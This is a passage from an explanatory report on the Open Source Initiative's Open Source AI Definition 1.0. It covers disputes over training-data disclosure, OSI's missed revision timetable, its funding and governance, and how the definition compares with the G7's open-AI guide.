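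The toy model is a deliberate exaggeration, but the author cited research showing that large language models also memorise and repeat some of their training data. Nobody else replied in the thread. The author later complained about this and described GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, doing something similar with a file from the current kernel.

The example is sometimes hard to fit into the wider argument because nothing about the model is hidden. Anyone can get the 1994 kernel, and the published code shows how to collect it, so a rule that developers must release their training data would not have excluded this model. The author wanted OSI to require developers to respect the licences on their data, which is different from requiring them to publish it.

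The model also does not prove that the definition lets anyone avoid the GPL. If the weights contain a copy of the kernel, the author probably had no right to offer them under the MIT licence, and complying with OSI's definition would not create that right. The OSD likewise does not prevent people from putting a false licence on copied software. The same model might legitimately meet the definition if it were released under the GPL, which OSI also approves.

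The experiment does weaken the idea that licences have lost their central place. Piana is correct that lawyers do not know what rights, if any, a developer has in its weights. But other people may have rights in what the weights contain, and an approved licence from the developer cannot grant those rights. Version 1.0 requires the developer to say where the data came from, which helps others spot the problem, but not to show that it could lawfully release the resulting model.

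### The case for acting in 2024

Piana gives two reasons why OSI could not wait. The first is that companies were already selling or distributing models as "open source" that were far from it, which would dilute the term. He cites Llama as an example. The second is that the EU's AI Act had attached legal advantages to the label, "badly, alas!" in his words.

Kühn answers that OSI never secured a trademark on "open source", so it could not stop Meta from using the term, with or without a definition. That is true in law, but persuasion may have had some effect. Google and Microsoft dropped the term for such models, and Meta was later calling Llama 4 "open weight". The dilution argument is also weak because Llama's licence already broke the OSD, so OSI could reject it without a new definition. OSI did need one for models whose weights come under an approved licence but whose training remains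 secret, and those models illustrate Piana's problem better than Llama does.

Several critics believe that OSI has itself diluted the term "open source". Perens warns that a separate definition for AI invites others, perhaps "one per company". Tom Callaway, an open source strategist at Amazon Web Services, accuses OSI of stretching the brand to be more inclusive. Stephen O'Grady, an industry analyst, doubts that the term should extend to AI at all. No one has shown that version 1.0 has led to a spread of definitions, but these objections come from inside the open source industry and not only from free software campaigners.

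The argument from the AI Act has a gap, even on Piana's own summary of the Act. By his account, providers of general-purpose models escape some duties if they release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. These conditions do not include releasing training code or describing the data in enough detail to build an equivalent system. A developer could therefore qualify for the exemption without meeting OSI's definition. OSI may influence how regulators read the Act, but version 1.0 does not decide who gets the exemption.

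Kühn objects more fundamentally to the timing. The OSD came after more than a decade of experience with free software, he argues, whereas OSI had only a handful of language models to study in 2024. OSI also refused to publish a definition that no existing system could meet. He thinks this favoured the companies that had moved first, and that it treated their habits as legitimate. Kühn admits that he does not yet know whether free, public training data is the only way to respect users' rights, and thinks a good answer will take at least ten years. He would have published the same text as recommendations rather than as a definition.

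### What Piana has conceded, and since when he has been silent

Piana and Kühn agree that AI is still poorly understood, but they draw different conclusions. Piana told Cassel that the definition left room for change because our collective understanding of what AI does, and of what people need to modify a language model, "is limited now". He expected it to improve with use. Kühn concludes that OSI should have waited.

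Piana and Kühn disagree mainly about whether OSI can correct a mistake later. Piana assumes that it can. Hinds took a similar view when she told The New Stack that the definition was meant to "drive a stake in the ground" and give others something to work with. Kühn predicts that once developers rely on version 1.0, OSI will find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems no longer count as open source. OSI has reduced that risk somewhat by refusing to certify systems, since it has no certificates to withdraw, but developers who have advertised their models as compliant would still resist a stricter rule.

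In his slides, Piana also admitted the loss of a director and some funding, and he listed "open criticism" next to the endorsements. He did not claim that the critics had changed their minds.

Piana's last known public argument for the definition dates from December 2024. He has stayed involved in the subject as a director, and the Open Source Initiative (2025) lists him on the programme committee of an online event about data in October 2025. He has not published an answer to Perens, Kühn or the FSF in either role. In his statement for a 2026 election at the Eclipse Foundation, another open source organisation, he calls for building bridges and giving open source more weight in public debate, but does not mention the definition (Eclipse Foundation, *Carlo Piana 2026 candidate*).

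## Has OSI revised the definition?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has not revised the definition. Its website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December 2026, and no later version or draft has appeared. OSI has promised a revision several times, and in February 2025 it gave itself until the last quarter of 2026 to fix the main problems. It has also begun to describe the rule on training data as stricter than it is in the text.

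### Plans for a new version

OSI expected from the start to revise the text. Maffulli (2024), in *Members Newsletter*, told OSI's supporters just after the release that the principles would stay the same, but that OSI might need to "clarify or even change certain requirements" as people came to understand the technology better. A committee would work out how to do this. OSI's minutes show that the board had approved a charter for an Open Source AI Committee in March 2024, on Piana's motion. The committee was to suggest changes to the text every quarter, which would have produced about eight rounds by now. The minutes of the board meetings in September 2025 and in January, February and May 2026 don't record any suggested changes.

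The clearest timetable dates from February 2025, when OSI held a town hall for its affiliated organisations. In his slides for the meeting, *Open Source and AI*, Maffulli called version 1.0 a "conversation starter" and set out two years of work. In 2025 OSI would form a working group to record the major issues, track what developers released and on what terms, and collect feedback on its forum and at conferences. It also wanted to look beyond language models to medicine, biotechnology and computer vision. In 2026 it would run a process to resolve the issues by the end of the fourth quarter. Version 1.0 took a year from the start of public drafting, so OSI has almost certainly missed that deadline.

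OSI did some of the work it had planned for 2025. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists a white paper and a three-day online event in October, both on data governance, and a research paper that grew out of an August workshop in Berkeley. The report does not list the planned working group on the definition or the planned further testing of AI systems with partners. OSI's forum drew little feedback. OSI posted a summary of the definition's first ten months there in September 2025, and three months later nobody had replied, according to the forum index.

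In October 2025, OSI was to report in a talk at the All Things Open conference on recommendations to its board for "clear and actionable steps toward an updated version", according to All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). OSI has not made the recommendations public, and the recaps it published of five sessions it hosted at the conference do not include this talk. In January 2026 two staff members, Katie Steen-James and Jordan Maris, briefed the directors on the "status and next steps" of the definition. The minutes, the Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026), give no details and record no vote on the subject. They do include a remark by Catharina Maracke, Piana's predecessor as chair, that a conversation about open source AI is taking place thanks to OSI.

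### A new director and less money

OSI had no permanent executive director at the time of that briefing. Maffulli had left in October 2025. At his last board meeting, a month earlier, the directors considered setting up advisory councils, including one on AI and data, but put the idea off until they had hired his successor, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Face to Face Board Meeting* (2025). OSI advertised for a director who would build consensus around key initiatives, "including the next version" of the definition. The board chose Duane O'Brien, who was due to start in mid-April 2026.

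OSI was also short of money. Its revenue fell from $1.09 million in 2024 to $667,000 in 2025, and its grant income fell from $249,000 to $50,000. In 2025 it spent about $58,000 on its AI programme and $378,000 on policy and standards, where EU cybersecurity law took up much of its effort. In January 2026 Tracy Hinds, then chair, told the board that OSI was running low on funds because it was late in securing its next grant from the Sloan Foundation, which had helped to pay for drafting the definition. OSI could hardly have afforded in 2026 to repeat the process it used for version 1.0, when it hired outside facilitators and held workshops on five continents.

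These difficulties help explain the delay, although OSI has not given them as the reason. In its annual report, published in June 2026, OSI still said it "will advance" the definition that year.

### The fellowship and the salons

By the summer of 2026, OSI was speaking less definitely about a new version. In *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*, OSI said it had concluded from two years of feedback that it needed a programme "inclusive of but broader than the OSAID". The announcement does not say which criticisms of the text OSI accepted.

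The programme centres on a two-year fellowship with Duke University, held by Gabriel Toscano, who had studied models labelled "open" with OSI's support. The directors approved it in May, on condition that it cost no more than the funds on hand, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2026-05-22 Board Meeting* (2026). Its sponsors include Google, which never published an endorsement of version 1.0, and Amazon Web Services, whose open source strategist Tom Callaway had criticised that version.

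Toscano's duties cover research, running workshops, and tracking AI policy around the world and comparing it with the definition's principles. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship* lists the definition's impact as one workshop theme, "including an exploration of potential updates or revisions". The job advertisement was written on the assumption that there would be a next version, but the fellowship's terms leave open whether OSI will change anything and set no date for deciding.

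The first workshop of this kind, the Open Source AI Salon, took place in Raleigh on 21 October 2026, the day after the All Things Open conference. OSI invited a small group of experts and asked them not to share the RSVP link, according to its *Open Source AI Salon* (2026). It scheduled a second salon in Barcelona for 27 October. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) lists the agenda as the definition's effects, its practical use in different sectors and its future. OSI's earlier announcement, *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026* (2026), described the Raleigh meeting as a way to seed its research agenda and advance the definition's "practical implementation".

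The salons follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This rule may bring in companies that did not speak up in 2024 because the process was fast and fully public. But outsiders cannot tell who argued for a change or whose interests it would serve. Critics who thought the original process unfair are unlikely to trust a revision that begins this way unless OSI later opens the drafting to everyone.

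### A stricter reading of the data rule

The text that the Open Source Initiative's board adopted, as reproduced in its minutes, requires "sufficiently detailed information about the data" but does not require the developer to publish the data.

OSI has since summarised the rule differently. In the February 2025 slides, Maffulli listed "the actual training dataset" among version 1.0's requirements, with the footnote "when legally possible". Maria Skampoura, who reported on the town hall for the Joomla Community Magazine, understood that developers must release all the data they legally and technically can. In September 2025, OSI wrote that an open source AI must provide "the complete training data", or detailed information about it when distribution isn't possible. These summaries agree with the FAQ, in which OSI tells developers to share open data, but they go further than the definition.

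The difference matters for data that a developer could publish but would rather keep private, such as an engineering firm's own repair records. The wording of version 1.0 lets the firm describe the records without publishing them, but under Maffulli's summary it has to publish them because no law prevents it. The hospital may withhold its patients' files on either reading.

OSI's account of a later document suggests that the text of version 1.0 does not support the stricter reading. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a non-binding guide to the vocabulary of open AI, which OSI's staff had helped to draft over three months. In the guide's "Open Source AI" tier, one of four, developers may withhold training data only "where sharing is legally or technically impossible" (G7, 2026). This is very close to what Maffulli had presented as OSI's own rule. Yet the Open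 Source Initiative (2026) writes that the G7 criteria broadly follow version 1.0 but restrict the exceptions to publishing data. OSI would have had no such difference to report if version 1.0 already restricted them in that way.

The G7 rule is also looser in that it requires data information only for data that isn't published, whereas version 1.0 requires a description of all the data. A developer who published a collection of text without explaining where it came from or how it was filtered could satisfy the G7's condition on data but not OSI's. The ministers copied version 1.0's wording for the description almost exactly.

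Adopting the stricter reading would take a small change to the text, perhaps a single sentence, and would meet some of the critics' objections. It would not satisfy Perens, who regards all the training data as source code, or the Free Software Foundation, which would still call the hospital's model nonfree. It would also be hard to reconcile with Piana's argument that training data was never equivalent to source code, because it would require developers to release data wherever they could. Until OSI changes the text, a developer can rely on it and ignore the summaries. OSI does not certify systems, so it has not had to choose between the two readings in a real case.

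### The attempt to repeal the definition

Bradley Kuhn stood for OSI's board in 2025 on the single issue of repealing version 1.0. OSI required candidates to sign the directors' agreement, which commits them to publicly supporting all board decisions. Kuhn did not sign it as written, and OSI left him out of the results, so the election remains disputed.

An organisation can reasonably expect its directors to accept a majority vote, and the agreement would have left Kuhn free to argue for repeal within the board. But he could not have campaigned for repeal in public, a heavy restriction for someone whose entire platform was to reverse a board decision.

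The board confirmed Piana for another term and appointed two new directors, Ruth Suehle and McCoy Smith. The polls only advise the board, which makes the appointments, so the Open Source Initiative describes Suehle as "recommended by Affiliates" and Smith as recommended by individual supporters. If Kuhn had won, he would have been one of about eleven directors, so the election could have put an advocate of repeal on the board but could not have created a majority for it.

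OSI held no board election in spring 2026. Deb Bryant, the interim executive director, had proposed the pause to the board in January. Only one of the three employees who had run the elections remained, and Bryant thought a new executive director should not have to start at the same time as a changed board. She also said that public elections had not made the board more representative, as originally intended, and that "recent public concern" made this a good time to reconsider them. Josh Berkus, who had opposed setting the definition's deadline in 2024, cast the only vote against the pause.

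The directors then set up a working group on governance, including Piana, to recommend a new model by September. They also extended the terms of two colleagues to October 2026, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026). Nothing in the minutes links the pause to the definition, and the staffing problem was real. Still, the pause closed members' only formal route to press for repeal that year. It also weakened Maffulli's claim in his slides that the election of two-thirds of the board was evidence of OSI's independence.

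### Verdicts after the first year

A year after the release, Perens judged that openwashing persisted and that most vendors rejected OSI's authority to define open source AI. OSI agrees with him about openwashing. It wrote in September 2025 that many people still use "open source AI" to mean open weights only. Maffulli acknowledges in his slides that none of the top commercial releases meets the definition, though he lists this as a complaint that the text is too restrictive. In a post about the G7 guide, the analyst firm RedMonk calls adoption "minimal". The G7 ministers refer in the guide to an "absence of commonly accepted definitions", even though OSI helped them write it.

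OSI gives a more hopeful account of the first year. It cites new open datasets such as EleutherAI's Common Pile, governments that fund open source AI or provide computing power for it, and AI2's OLMo models. These are advances for open AI, but OSI does not show that the definition caused them, and OLMo was already available for volunteers to review in 2024.

The definition has had more visible influence on lawmakers. Members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission in 2025 to criticise companies that call their AI open source while restricting its use, and OSI counts the letter as part of its work to promote the definition. Maris told the town hall that policymakers in Brussels had only two visions of open source AI to choose between, Meta's and OSI's. He works for OSI, so he is not a neutral source, but Perens's verdict is about vendors and doesn't address the definition's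 influence on lawmakers.

Amanda Brock, who leads OpenUK, would have developers state separately how open their weights, code and data are. RedMonk also expects open source AI to need a spectrum of openness, and the G7 ministers say that openness "is not binary". Maffulli answers that open source is a threshold. He argues that Linux and BSD, two free operating systems, have very different licences but are both open source because both meet the minimum.

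A user choosing a model would learn more from Brock's approach, since two models that both fail OSI's test may differ greatly in what they offer. A regulator applying the AI Act needs a threshold, because a developer either gets the exemption or does not. The G7 guide combines the two approaches by asking developers to say which components they have released and reserving the name "Open Source AI" for systems that meet set conditions.
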